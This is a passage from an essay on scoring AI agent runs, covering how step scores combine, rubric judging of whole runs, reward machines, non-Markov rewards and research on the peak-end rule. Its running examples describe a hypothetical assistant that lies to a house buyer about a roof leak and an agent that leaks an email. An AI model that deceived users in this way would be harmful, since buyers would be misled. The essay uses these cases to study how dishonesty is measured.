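In this scheme, the score at each assessment depends on the history. Step-by-step scoring could also use the history, by giving each moment a single fairness score that takes earlier steps into account. Alamdari and colleagues call such rules *timepoint-first* and show that they can discard information about who was treated badly. Their vaccine distribution example can be adapted to show this precisely.

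Countries A and B are each due 40,000 doses, and each month one of them receives a shipment of 20,000. One plan sends the shipments in the order A, B, A, B and another in the order A, B, B, A. Under both plans, the gap between the countries is 20,000 doses after the first and third months and zero after the second and fourth. Any score based only on the size of the gap will therefore be the same for both plans every month, even though A is ahead both times under the first plan and each country is ahead once under the second.

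W can distinguish the plans only if its inputs include the separate totals for A and B. Alamdari and colleagues suggest subtracting the average from each person's status at every assessment and adding up the differences over time. The score is the negative of the sum of the squares of these totals. The table counts doses in thousands and includes the two plans from their example.

| Shipments | A's total difference | B's total difference | Score |
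| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, A, B, B | +40 | −40 | −3,200 |
| A, B, A, B | +20 | −20 | −800 |
| A, B, B, A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 to each country every month | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The tie at the bottom is questionable. Under A, B, B, A, country B has no vaccine for the first month, and a later lead doesn't help people who fell ill in the meantime. Letting gains and losses balance out makes sense for restaurants, but for vaccines we might also want to limit how far any country can fall behind. COVAX, a real vaccine programme, aimed for participating countries to progress at the same rate, and its allocation algorithm used the record of past deliveries.

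The status function must also specify how long an old disadvantage counts. *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (2025) proposes giving older events less weight, partly because the agent then needs only a limited memory. If Cara missed out a year ago, her friends may well agree that it no longer matters, but people in a country where a late delivery led to deaths will probably think it still does.

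### Rubrics for whole runs

Fairness schemes work when we can count what each person received. For most values, evaluators now give a language model the whole run and a *rubric*, a list of questions to answer about the run. *Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) does this for 4,335 tasks in 394 simulated environments, such as a workplace system the agent can search and edit. Each task sets two values against each other without mentioning the conflict. Its rubric is based on the differences between two model runs, one leaning toward each value. All the rubrics are made according to a common template, and psychologists check each one.

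The judge scores each question 0, 1 or 2 by matching the agent's behaviour to written descriptions. The score for a value is the weighted total divided by the highest possible total, then rescaled. We could write such a rubric for honesty in the house sale, with a weight of 3 on whether the buyer knew about the leak by the end and 1 on whether the assistant answered questions truthfully. If the assistant corrects the lie in trajectory C, it might get 2 on the first question and 1 on the second, for a score of 7/8 before rescaling. Without the correction, it might get 0 and 1, for a score of 1/8. The two versions have identical step scores, so any rule for combining those scores would rate them the same.

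However, the rubric still uses a weighted average, now over questions instead of steps. Good scores on enough other questions could therefore offset a low score for misleading the buyer. An evaluator who thinks nothing makes up for a serious lie needs a threshold or a veto here too.

Dong and colleagues tested 14 models and collected more than 60,000 runs. On tasks based on HEXACO, a personality inventory, 13 of the 14 models ranked honesty and humility among their two lowest priorities, and 12 ranked conscientiousness among their top three. Models also showed different values when acting as agents than when answering multiple-choice versions of the same items. That difference is a good reason to judge what models do, though it doesn't by itself show that the whole run is the right unit to judge. A better reason to judge the whole run is that harm can build up gradually, as in Sun and colleagues'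 tests of safety monitors.

Han, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-TRACE*, use rubrics to train agents that repair software. For each problem, a model writes a rubric covering, for example, which files the agent should change and whether it repeats useless tests. A second model scores the completed run from 0 to 1. If that score is s, the reward is

- (1 − γ)s when the repair fails its tests
- γ + (1 − γ)s when it passes,

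where γ is between ½ and 1. With γ = 0.6, a failed run can earn at most 0.4 and a successful one at least 0.6, so a tidy failure never beats a messy success. Compared with training on test results alone, this raised the share of problems solved from 36.2% to 38.9% for a small model and from 61.1% to 63.5% for a larger one. Both models also used about 10% less text per problem. These are modest gains on a task where tests can confirm success, and there is no equivalent test for honesty.

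### Checking a verdict and acting on it

Verdicts on whole runs are hard to check. A second reader may need only one message and some background to check that message's score, but they need to read all 64 turns to check a verdict on a 64-turn run. Dong and colleagues reduce the problem by asking narrow questions and describing the behaviour that earns each mark, so a reader can look for the relevant passage. This is less of a problem for fairness schemes, because once people have agreed on U, B and W, anyone with a record of the dinners can recalculate the score.

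A verdict on the whole also doesn't identify which step to change. In SWE-TRACE, every action in a run gets the same credit during training, so a bad action in a good run is reinforced along with the rest. One remedy is to replace a single step and judge the run again. This works well for trajectory B, where replacing the lie with the truth about the roof would greatly change the verdict. The result is less clear when steps do harm only in combination. In the email leak, omitting either the reading or the sending would have prevented all the harm, so each step seems fully responsible. The evaluator then has to decide which action the agent should have avoided. If the task required the agent to read the document, it should have avoided sending the email.

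Han and colleagues also use their scorer to give the agent more guidance while it works. The scorer rates the run so far with each possible next action added, and the agent takes the action with the highest score. This raised the larger model's success rate from 63.5% to 71.2%. These are in effect step scores again, but each one depends on everything the agent has already done, so someone who believes in judging wholes first can accept them. But the scorer has to predict how the run will continue, so actualists and possibilists will again disagree about whether it should assume that the agent will carry on as it usually does or as well as it can.

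The most serious objection is that these verdicts depend on the judge. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) notes that a rubric which represents a range of values for one group of evaluators may not do so for another. Step scores also depend on a judge, who has to decide, for example, that an evasive message deserves 0.5. But a judge of whole runs has more to decide, including which relations between steps matter and how much. Even in the dinners example, where everyone agrees on the facts, moving from one assessment to two changed a score from 8 to 0.

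Evaluators can limit this freedom by fixing the rubrics before they see any runs and having people with different interests each write their own. If Cara's rubric and Ana's rank two assistants in opposite orders, averaging the results would hide the disagreement that the group most needs to discuss.

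## Whether every rule can be rewritten as a sum of step rewards

Someone who adds up step scores and someone who looks only at the worst step disagree about the lie in trajectory B. But we can also write the worst-step rule as a sum if the number we add for each step may depend on the steps before it. The same is true of almost every rule in the earlier sections. So either the disagreement is only about notation, or "sum" must have a narrower meaning than it first appears to.

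### Rewarding each step for the change it makes

Let f be any rule that gives a number to a run of any length. After each step, we score the run so far and give the agent the difference from the previous score:

rₜ = f(x₁, …, xₜ) − f(x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), with r₁ = f(x₁).

For three steps the rewards add up to

f(x₁) + [f(x₁, x₂) − f(x₁)] + [f(x₁, x₂, x₃) − f(x₁, x₂)] = f(x₁, x₂, x₃).

The intermediate scores cancel, so only the score of the whole run remains. The argument assumes nothing about f.

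For the minimum, the agent remembers the lowest score so far. The first step earns its own score. Every later step earns min(0, new score − lowest so far), which is zero unless the step sets a new low. For the average, the agent remembers the number of steps so far and the sum of their scores. The table gives the rewards for trajectories B and C under both rules.

| Message | B: score | B: reward, minimum | B: reward, average | C: score | C: reward, minimum | C: reward, average |
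| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.075 |
| 5 | 0 | −0.9 | −0.18 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.045 |
| Total | 3.6 | 0 | 0.72 | 3.6 | 0 | 0.72 |

The rewards add up to the right totals, but they are a poor measure of how honest each message was. Under the minimum, the lie is penalized 0.9 in B and not at all in C. Under the average, a candid message in C gets ten times as much reward when it comes second as when it comes last.

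*Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* (Nägele, Olle and colleagues, 2024) proves that the rewriting also works when chance plays a part. If the agent's state includes the necessary memory, the expected sum of the new rewards equals the expected score under f, so standard learning algorithms apply. In the worst case, the memory has to hold every past score. Many rules need much less: one number for the minimum or the product, two for the average, and three for the Sharpe ratio, an investment measure that divides the average return by the standard deviation of returns.

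The function f doesn't have to use step scores. Suppose an evaluator reads the whole correspondence and adds 0.5 if the assistant corrects its lie about the roof. The version of C with a correction then scores 4.10, and the message that makes the correction earns 1.4 instead of 0.9. The evaluator could also award all 4.10 to the last message and nothing to the earlier ones. Both lists of rewards have the same total, so the total score for a run doesn't determine what each step earns.

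As a proof of the reward hypothesis, this has two limits. First, the rule must give each run a number. This excludes ELECTRE, where some runs are incomparable, and the self-torturer, whose preferences form a loop. It also excludes leximin when scores can take any value between 0 and 1, because each possible lowest score would need its own gap on the number line and, as in the proof about endless streams, there aren't enough gaps. Second, we must compare agents by their expected score. This excludes goals that concern all the runs together, such as maximising sales while keeping expected honesty above a floor.

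### Moments that depend on other moments

Philosophers of well-being have had the same argument about lives. Velleman's case against adding up the value of a life's moments assumes that events at other times can't affect how well someone is doing at a given moment. Dorsey rejects this assumption. He imagines someone who wanders into a theatre full of college athletes and wins the Heisman Trophy, college football's best-known award. The moment is good for that person, but surely less good than for a player who has worked towards it for years. If a moment's value can depend on its relations to other moments, we can account for those relations and still add up the value of each moment.

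Dorsey distinguishes this from a backward calculation that first values the whole life and then divides the total among its moments. On his view, the value of the moments explains the value of the life. Rewriting a rule with differences is closer to the backward calculation, since it starts from scores for whole histories. Dorsey also points out that his view need not rank any two lives differently from Velleman's, so we can't decide between the two views by judging which life is better.

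Brown replies in *Additive Value and the Shape of a Life* that this is not enough for an additive theory. Even if relations between events can affect the value of moments, they might also add value directly to the life. To keep the theory additive, Dorsey has to say that they contribute only through the moments. Brown has two objections to that stronger claim.

One objection is that if later success can redeem early hardship, and all of this value belongs to moments, then the early moments were better than they seemed. Brown imagines an athlete who wins the trophy and, at a party a year later, is so insufferable about it that all their friends leave. On this view, the moment of winning may have been much less good than it appeared, and nobody can know how well someone is doing until their life is over. Dorsey accepts that later events can affect an earlier moment's value, but Brown finds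 it simpler to say that they affect the value of the life.

Brown also objects that Dorsey's view undermines the example that started the debate. The improving and declining lives were supposed to contain equal sums of momentary well-being. If those sums leave out the relations between events, including them makes the sums unequal, and we need no special theory to explain why the life with the larger sum is better. If the sums already include the relations, an additive theory implies that the lives are equally good, which contradicts the intuition that the improving life is better. Dorsey could say that the lives are equal only before we adjust for relations. Brown answers that this description presupposes Dorsey's theory, so the example can't be independent evidence for it.

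Rewriting the rule with differences helps with the objection about the future. It counts the damage done at the party in the party's reward, because that is when the score of the life so far falls, and it leaves the reward for winning unchanged. A sum therefore doesn't need retroactive effects, although Dorsey's version has them.

Rewriting a rule with differences doesn't answer the objection about equal sums. Glasgow's rule, for example, adds 0.5 times the rise from the first score to the last. Rewritten this way, it gives the messages in C rewards of 0, 1.35, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9, and those in B rewards of 0.9 four times and then −0.45. The totals, 4.05 and 3.15, are correct, but the two lists no longer contain the same numbers in a different order, which was the reason for comparing B with C.

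We can state the disagreement only if we can score each step without looking at the others. The claim that a run's value is the sum of those scores is substantive, and it is false on the worst-step view, Glasgow's view and the view from organic unities. Nearly every rule can be rewritten as a sum of some step rewards, so being able to rewrite a rule this way is no reason to favour adding.

A step score may still depend on the situation, such as whether the buyer already knows about the roof. The lowest score so far is a different kind of fact, because the buyer learns just as much from a candid answer about the boiler whether the assistant's worst earlier message scored 0 or 0.9. Someone who defends the sum by adding the lowest score so far to the description of each step still writes the total as a sum, but has accepted the worst-step view.

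### Tasks that no reward on the current step can express

The difference between the two kinds of sum matters when building an agent. Standard reinforcement learning uses *Markov* rewards, which depend only on the current state and action, or also on the next state. A history-dependent reward needs extra memory, and the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the length of the run.

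Suppose an agent in a benefits office handles two applicants in identical circumstances, one after the other. We want it to treat them alike, either approving both or declining both. Let a₁ and d₁ be the rewards for approving and declining the first applicant, and a₂ and d₂ those for the second. The consistent policies earn a₁ + a₂ and d₁ + d₂, and the inconsistent ones earn a₁ + d₂ and d₁ + a₂. Each pair adds up to a₁ + a₂ + d₁ + d₂, so the two consistent policies can't both score higher than the two inconsistent ones, whatever rewards we choose. If the state records the first decision, step rewards can express the rule, because we can give a reward of 1 whenever the second decision matches the first.

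*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that no Markov reward can express some tasks, whether the task is specified as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories of a fixed length. In one example, an agent on a grid should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. If the state is only the agent's position, no Markov reward makes the four acceptable policies better than all the others, because the reward for moving left from a square can't depend on which way the agent moved elsewhere.

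They also tested random tasks in small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some tasks had no suitable Markov reward, and such tasks became more common as the acceptable policies differed more from one another. So the problem isn't confined to contrived examples, at least in environments this small.

Abel and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that a designer can use in advance to find a suitable reward or learn that none exists. It works if the designer can describe the environment completely and the rewards can be any real numbers. The result may not carry over to a new environment, because some tasks have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

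Step rewards cannot express one of their examples even with unlimited memory. The task is to prefer one of two policies that differ only in what the agent would do in a state it never reaches. Bowling and colleagues exclude such preferences by assumption, since the two policies produce identical histories. An assistant that would lie about the roof if asked, but is never asked, has the same trajectory as one that would tell the truth. We may have good reason to prefer the second assistant, but no way of scoring trajectories can express that preference, whether or not it uses a sum.

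### Values with different time horizons

The need for memory can also arise when each value, taken separately, has a perfectly ordinary reward. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, illustrates this with an agent that can either work or play each day. A day of play is worth 0.5, and the value of future play halves with each day of delay. A day of work is worth 0.3, with a discount factor of 0.9. Adding the two totals gives:

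| Plan | Value |
| --- | --- |
| Play every day | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. But tomorrow the agent faces the same choice with the same rewards, so it plays again and ends up with the worst plan in the table.

The problem is general. Pitis assumes that each objective and their combination satisfy the axioms of expected utility, that the agent's later preferences agree with its earlier plans, and that plans that are equally good for every objective are equally good overall. The combination must then be a weighted sum of the objectives. Suppose two plans are equally good for play but differ for work. Adding the same day to the start of both must multiply the difference in their overall value by 0.9. If the plans differ only for play, it must multiply the difference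 by 0.5. A single discount can't do both, so no Markov reward can represent the combination when the objectives have different discounts.

The solution is to let the weights change with the history. After one day, the weight on play falls from 1 to 0.5 and the weight on work from 1 to 0.9. Starting work on the second day is then worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, and playing for another day before working is worth 0.25 + 2.43 = 2.68, so the agent keeps to its plan. The agent has to remember only one number per objective. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues learn value systems from people using fixed weights, which are consistent if all the values share a discount. If people care about promptness mainly today and about honesty for years to come, fixed weights could make an agent put off honesty in the same way.

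The drawback of this memory is that it binds the agent to its first day's preferences forever. Pitis suggests letting their influence fade. In a variant where the agent gradually comes to value occasional play, one rate of fading leads it to play once, work for 23 days, and then play every tenth day. Judged by the first day's preferences, this plan is worth 3.163, while the best plan is worth 3.200.

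### Reward machines

A *reward machine* compactly stores the part of the history that matters for the reward. *Reward Machines* (2020) introduces it as a kind of finite-state machine, which is always in one of a fixed number of internal states. Events in the environment move it between these states, and each move carries a reward. *RM-VLM* (2026) explains that a history-dependent reward becomes Markov once we add the machine's internal state to the environment's state. That paper builds the machines from task descriptions in ordinary language.

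For the house sale, a machine with two internal states could track whether the buyer currently believes a lie about the roof. It starts in "not misled". A lie moves it to "misled" with a reward of −1, and a correction moves it back with a reward of 0.5. Any other message leaves the state unchanged and has a reward of 0. Trajectory C totals −0.5 with a correction and −1 without one. An assistant that repeatedly lies and then corrects the lie loses 0.5 each time, so it gains nothing from the cycle. The machine's rules show which facts about the past affect the reward, which is harder to see when a neural network produces the score.

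A reward machine can also express the minimum if honesty scores come in a few grades, by using one internal state for each possible lowest grade. Because it has finitely many states, it can't express rules that need unlimited counting, such as checking that an assistant kept all its promises when there is no cap on how many can be outstanding. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025) extends reward machines to tasks that involve counting or conditions with parameters. Ordinary reward machines also attach one fixed number to each move, although real scores are often noisy. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) replaces that number with a probability distribution.

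### Changing the rule and keeping the rewards

We can instead keep each step's reward and change how the learning algorithm combines the rewards. In *Recursive Reward Aggregation*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) do this for any rule that an algorithm can calculate one step at a time from a fixed number of running statistics. They work backwards from the end of the run. Each rule needs a starting value, an update for each reward r, and sometimes a final calculation.

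| Rule | Statistics | Starting value | Update | Final calculation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Discounted sum | total s | 0 | r + γs | none |
| Minimum | lowest m | ∞ | min(r, m) | none |
| Average | count n, total s | 0, 0 | n + 1, s + r | s/n |
| Range | highest h, lowest m | −∞, ∞ | max(r, h), min(r, m) | h − m |
| Variance | count n, total s, squares q | 0, 0, 0 | n + 1, s + r, q + r² | q/n − (s/n)² |

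If τ(s) is the statistic for everything that happens from state s onwards, and ▷ stands for the update, then

τ(s) = r ▷ τ(s′),

where s′ is the next state. For the discounted sum this is the Bellman equation, the basis of most reinforcement learning: the value of a state is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state.

Suppose the assistant has two messages left. It can give a candid answer that scores 0.9, after which the buyer will ask about the confidential lawsuit and the best reply will score 0.4. Or it can give a more guarded answer that scores 0.6, and the next reply will also score 0.6. To maximize the minimum score, we work backward from the end, starting with ∞. The last replies give min(0.4, ∞) = 0.4 and min(0.6, ∞) = 0.6. One step earlier, the candid answer gives min(0.9, 0.4) = 0.4 and the guarded answer gives min(0.6, 0.6) = 0.6, so the assistant chooses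 the guarded answer. If it maximized the sum instead, it would choose the candid answer, by 1.3 to 1.2.

Under the rewriting with differences, every reward after the opening lie in trajectory C is zero, whatever the assistant does next. The backward recursion ignores the past, so an assistant that has already lied still prefers the continuation with the highest minimum. This removes one objection to training on the worst step, which is that a serious fault leaves an agent with no reason to behave well afterwards.

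Ignoring the past can lead to the wrong choice when the score is an average. Suppose the assistant has just sent a message scored 0.2 and can finish with either one message at 0.8 or three at 0.75. The single message has the better average over the remaining steps, but the three messages give the whole run a better average, 0.61 against 0.50. Tang and colleagues prove that their recursion holds for a policy that is best from every state, but no such policy exists here. An agent that remembers the count and total so far, as in the method of Nägele and colleagues, can choose correctly. The recursion also excludes rules such as the median, which cannot be computed exactly from a fixed number of running statistics.

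In their experiments, changing only the rule greatly changed behaviour. In one task, a simulated lunar landing, agents trained on the discounted sum descended smoothly, those trained on the maximum fired their engines aggressively and risked hard landings, and those trained on the minimum came down cautiously. When the researchers subtracted the variance of the rewards from the sum, the lander stayed in the air until the mission ended, which might surprise a designer who thinks of variance as a measure of steadiness. It avoided landing because any landing, good or bad, brings an unusually large reward or penalty.

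Nägele and colleagues penalised an agent's top speed in the same landing task. Their rewritten rewards balanced landing well and limiting top speed better than the usual penalty on squared speed at every step. This is good evidence that it can be worth optimising the rule we care about instead of an additive substitute.

The evidence from investment is weaker. Both groups trained agents to divide money among 11 sectors of the US stock market so as to maximise the Sharpe ratio. In Tang and colleagues' tests, the recursive method reached 1.12, the rewritten rewards 0.48, and an older approximation 0.29. But the standard deviations across five training runs were between 0.79 and 1.22, larger than most of the differences. Nägele and colleagues found that optimising the exact ratio did better than the approximation in the years used for training (13.33 against 10.51). In later years it made no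 significant difference (0.51 against 0.53).

### Expected minimum and minimum of expectations

When an agent's behaviour is partly random, we also have to decide whether to average over possible runs before or after combining the step scores. The order doesn't matter if we add the scores, but it can change the verdict if we take their minimum.

Suppose an assistant sends two messages, and a separate coin flip decides whether each one is candid (scored 1) or a lie (scored 0). Each message has an expected score of 0.5, so the minimum of the expected scores is 0.5, but the expected minimum score depends on how the two flips are related.

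| Coin flips | Expected sum | Minimum of expectations | Expected minimum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One flip decides both messages the same way | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Two independent flips | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| One flip decides which message is the lie | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

In the bottom row every run contains a lie, which the expected minimum registers and the minimum of expectations misses.

Maximising the expected minimum may also require memory. In an example from Nägele and colleagues, the first reward is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The agent then chooses between a certain 0 and a gamble that gives 1 with probability 0.9 and −2 with probability 0.1. After a 1, it should gamble, which raises the expected minimum from 0 to 0.7. After a −1, it should take the certain 0, because the gamble can lower the minimum but can't raise it. An agent that remembers the first reward achieves an expected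 minimum of −0.15. An earlier method without this memory always takes the certain 0 and achieves −0.5. Always gambling also requires no memory and would give −0.2, so 0.3 of that method's 0.35 shortfall comes from how it handles chance and 0.05 from its lack of memory.

Tang and colleagues consider both quantities legitimate objectives for different purposes. For scoring conduct, the choice depends on where the randomness comes from. If it comes from the scorer's errors, as in the earlier example of noisy scores, we should average before taking the minimum. If the assistant itself sometimes lies, we should take the minimum within each run first, because averaging across runs first would hide the lies. An evaluator who faces both kinds of randomness can average several scores for each message, take the lowest average in each run, and then average those minimums over runs.

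## Whether people's preferences about order are good evidence

Velleman's case for the uphill life starts from a preference he expects most people to share. Developers rely on similar preferences when they ask people which of two trajectories is better, train a *reward model* to predict the answers, and use that model to supply the rewards for training an agent. Velleman and the developers both assume that people can tell which of two sequences is better. Psychologists have tested this assumption mostly with unpleasant experiences, because it is fairly clear which of those involves less suffering.

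### The peak-end rule

In the best-known test, from *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993), 32 students held one hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In a second trial, they held the other hand in equally cold water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for another 30 while the water warmed to about 15°C, which still hurt. The longer trial included all the pain of the shorter one plus more, yet 22 of the 32 students chose to repeat the longer one.

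The students also rated their discomfort during each trial, on a scale from 0 to 14. It averaged about 8.4 after 60 seconds in both trials and fell by 2.65 during the extra 30 seconds of the longer one. Of the 21 students whose discomfort fell by at least two points, 17 chose the longer trial, while the other 11 students split almost evenly. In a repeat of the experiment without these ratings, 24 of 37 people chose the longer trial.

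Kahneman and colleagues explain the result by the *peak-end rule*: people judge an episode roughly by the average of its most intense moment and its last one. In a related finding, called *duration neglect*, the length of the episode makes little difference to the judgement. In an earlier study they describe, people read lists of discomfort ratings that someone else had supposedly given every five minutes. They judged 2, 5, 8, 4 much less unpleasant than 2, 5, 8, although the first list is the second plus five more minutes of discomfort.

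If we apply the rule to honesty and count the lowest score as the peak, trajectory A scores 0.65, D 0.50, C 0.45 and B 0. The assistant in B could then raise its score from 0 to 0.45 by following its lie with a friendly, truthful goodbye.

The cold-water choice violates *temporal monotonicity*, the principle that adding a painful moment to an episode can only make it worse. Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) treat this principle as logically compelling. They also argue for adding up pain over time, using the example of a series of painful injections: if nine injections are worse than seven by exactly the pain of two more, the total is a sum. That argument assumes separability, meaning that what each injection adds doesn't depend on the others, but the eighth might hurt more after seven others. Someone who rejects the sum can still accept monotonicity for pain, because it is a weaker condition.

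Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, randomly assigned 682 patients to an ordinary colonoscopy or to one with a gentler ending, in which the doctor left the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it. Patients in the second group reported less pain at the end (1.7 against 2.5 out of 10) and later remembered less total discomfort (4.4 against 4.9). Over the next five years or so, 53% of them returned for another colonoscopy, compared with 48% of the others. That difference was statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for the patients' medical history, the reason for the procedure and its findings. The modified procedure lasted less than a minute longer on average, so the trial is better evidence about gentle endings than about whether people prefer more pain.

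### How much endings count

The patients' remembered discomfort correlated more strongly with their average pain (0.56) than with either part of the peak-end rule, the worst moment (0.44) or the last three minutes (0.33). Its correlation with duration was only 0.10. Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022) found a similar pattern in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, which combined 174 results from many kinds of experience. The peak and end together had a correlation of 0.58 with people's overall evaluations, about the same as the plain average. Duration had almost no effect, and whether the experience was improving or getting worse predicted the evaluations less well than the peak and end did.

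This is stronger evidence for duration neglect than for a concern with order. An average neglects duration too, and it doesn't depend on order. The worst and last moments also tend to be bad when the whole episode is bad, so they can predict a judgement without having any extra influence on it.

To separate these influences, Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues (2025, *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!*) asked 1,889 people several times a day for four weeks how happy they were. Afterwards, the participants answered a question about their overall happiness, the wording of which varied. The table shows how strongly each of three features of the reports predicted that answer when the researchers considered them together.

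| Question | Average of all reports | Happiest moment | Last moment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How happy are you in general? | 0.52 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| How happy were you over the past four weeks? | 0.47 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| What was your average answer? | 0.67 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

The average was the strongest predictor every time. When people were asked for the average, neither the happiest nor the last moment had a significant effect, though the happiest week still did. Adding each person's upward or downward trend did not significantly improve the predictions.

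Endings matter even less in some settings. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust* reviews evidence that the effect of peaks and endings fades somewhere between three and seven weeks after an event, and that people rating a whole day largely ignore how it ended. In *No peak-end rule for simple positive experiences observed in children and adults*, Mah and Bernstein (2019) failed to replicate a study in which children were less satisfied with a chocolate bar followed by bubblegum than with the bar alone. In the first of their three experiments, people rated a Mars bar at 5.72 out of 7 and a Mars bar followed by a lollipop at 5.76. Receiving two sweets may be too brief to count as an episode, but an agent's run can also consist of a few separate acts, so the result may still apply.

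### Dinners, salaries and whole lives

People also care about order when they plan ahead, before there is anything to remember. Loewenstein and Prelec (1993), in *Preferences for Sequences of Outcomes*, asked 95 students about free dinners. Most preferred a fancy French restaurant to a local Greek one, and 80% of those wanted the French dinner in one month instead of two. But when the choice was which order to have both dinners in, one each month, 57% put the French dinner second. Discounting can't explain both answers, because the first gives more weight to the earlier month and the second to the later one.

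The preference for improvement weakens when the events are far apart. Of 48 museum visitors, 90% would choose to see an unpleasant aunt this weekend and friends the next, but only 52% would see the aunt first if the second visit were six months away.

In another experiment, museum visitors' choices directly violated separability. The visitors chose between two plans for five Saturday nights, with a French dinner on either the first or the third and meals at home on the rest. Most (88%) chose the third. When both plans also had a lobster dinner on the fifth Saturday, 51% preferred the French dinner on the first. Gilboa's rule can't account for this shift, because the lobster dinner changes nothing in the weeks next to either French dinner.

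Loewenstein and Prelec explain it by two motives, a liking for improvement and a liking for good things spread evenly. Their formula is

total + β(d₁ + … + dₙ) + σ(|d₁| + … + |dₙ|),

where dₜ is the enjoyment an even spread would have provided by period t, minus the enjoyment the person has actually had by then. A positive β favours improvement and a negative σ favours even spreading. Suppose a meal at home is worth 0, the French dinner 1 and the lobster 2, with β = 0.1 and σ = −0.2. Over three weekends, the formula gives these values:

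| Plan | Value |
| --- | --- |
| French, home, home | 0.70 |
| Home, French, home | 0.87 |
| French, home, lobster | 2.90 |
| Home, French, lobster | 2.80 |

Adding the lobster dinner reverses the ranking, as it did for many of the visitors. But people's reasons for spreading out good dinners don't carry over to conduct; for example, nobody wants an assistant to spread its lies evenly.

Some of Loewenstein and Prelec's explanations for why people prefer improvement are compatible with adding up the value of each moment. Someone who saves the best dinner for last enjoys looking forward to it, and someone who sees the aunt first stops dreading the visit. These feelings occur at particular moments, so a complete sum would include them, as Feldman argued about lives. Another explanation is that the last event is the easiest to recall, which gives no reason to think it matters more.

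In *End Effects of Rated Life Quality*, Diener, Wirtz and Oishi (2001) asked people to rate descriptions of whole lives. Participants thought a wonderful life that ended abruptly was better than the same life with some mildly pleasant years added, which the researchers called the James Dean effect. They also thought a terrible life was more desirable if it had extra years that were bad but less so. Fletcher could cite the first result to support his view that the end of a life counts for more. But the participants also gave little weight to how long a life lasted. Few philosophers would accept that the length of a happy life hardly matters, so anyone who uses these ratings as evidence about endings needs to explain why they aren't also good evidence about length.

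### Mistake or insight

Kahneman and colleagues call the choice of the longer cold-water trial a mistake. Most students wrongly said afterwards that the longer trial had caused less discomfort overall. On average they knew which trial was longer, but this had little influence on their choice, and one student remarked that the choice didn't seem to make much sense.

The other reading is that people rightly care about more than the total. A patient lives with the memory of a colonoscopy for years, and a better memory may make the next appointment easier to face. Broome (1996), in *More pain or less?*, asks whether doctors should therefore prolong a patient's pain to soften its end. Kahneman and colleagues expect that few patients would agree to this in advance, although people who have experienced both versions tend to prefer the longer one. A doctor could defend the extra minutes on the grounds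 that a better memory gets patients to return for screening, but the procedure itself would still have involved more pain.

Memory can't fully explain duration neglect, since people also neglected duration when they read lists of someone else's ratings. Showing such ratings as graphs can make the neglect disappear, apparently because duration is easier to take into account in a graph than in a list of numbers. Presentation also mattered when Loewenstein and Prelec asked people to schedule two free restaurant dinners. The median person planned the second dinner for 8 weeks away when there was no deadline and 26 weeks away when there was a two-year deadline, although the deadline didn't prevent anyone from going sooner. If people had a settled view about the best timing, neither the graphs nor the deadline should have mattered so much.

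A better test would ask people to choose before the experience, and again when the two options diverge. Kahneman and colleagues doubt that anyone would keep a hand in the water after 60 seconds if offered a dry towel, but they didn't test this. If people chose the towel and still preferred to repeat the longer trial, it would be hard to argue that they valued the gentler ending for itself. Researchers could also explain the conflict to participants and see which preference they keep.

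To test Velleman's view, researchers would have to keep the scores and their order fixed and change only how the events are related. He predicts that people will prefer the marriage in which later happiness grows out of the bad years, while the peak-end rule predicts no difference. An equivalent test for honesty would compare the two versions of trajectory C, one in which the assistant corrects its lie about the roof and one in which it candidly discusses the boiler. A preference for the correction would be good evidence that people respond to repair. The cold-water experiment can't provide this evidence because warming the water doesn't repair anything that happened earlier.

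Even when people respond to the meaning of events, their judgments could be confused. *Posthumous events affect rated quality and happiness of lives* reports that events after a person's death change how others rate both the quality of the life and the person's happiness. People can reasonably think a scientist's life went better if the work later succeeded, but that success can't change how happy the scientist was. Raters seem to let their general impression of the life influence their answers about happiness.

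### Judging people who change

Preferences about dinners and pain concern what happens to someone, but people give less credit for improvement when they judge what someone does. Chicago Booth's *The moral tipping point* describes experiments by Nadav Klein and Ed O'Brien (2016) on how much evidence people need before they think a person's character has changed. In one, Barbara, an office worker, sometimes held doors and complimented people, and at other times jumped queues and gossiped. Participants then imagined that her behaviour changed for the better or the worse, and the researchers recorded how many weeks the change had to last. Participants needed only a few bad acts to believe she had become worse, but many good ones to believe she had become better.

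This asymmetry may make sense as a judgement of character. Suppose an honest assistant lies in 1% of its messages and a dishonest one lies in 30%. The dishonest assistant is 30 times as likely to lie in a given message, while the honest one is only about 1.4 times as likely to be candid, so it takes ten candid messages to outweigh the evidence of one lie. If the assistant's character is fixed, the order of the messages doesn't matter, and trajectories B and C are equally good evidence of dishonesty. If its character can change, recent messages are better evidence of what it will do next.

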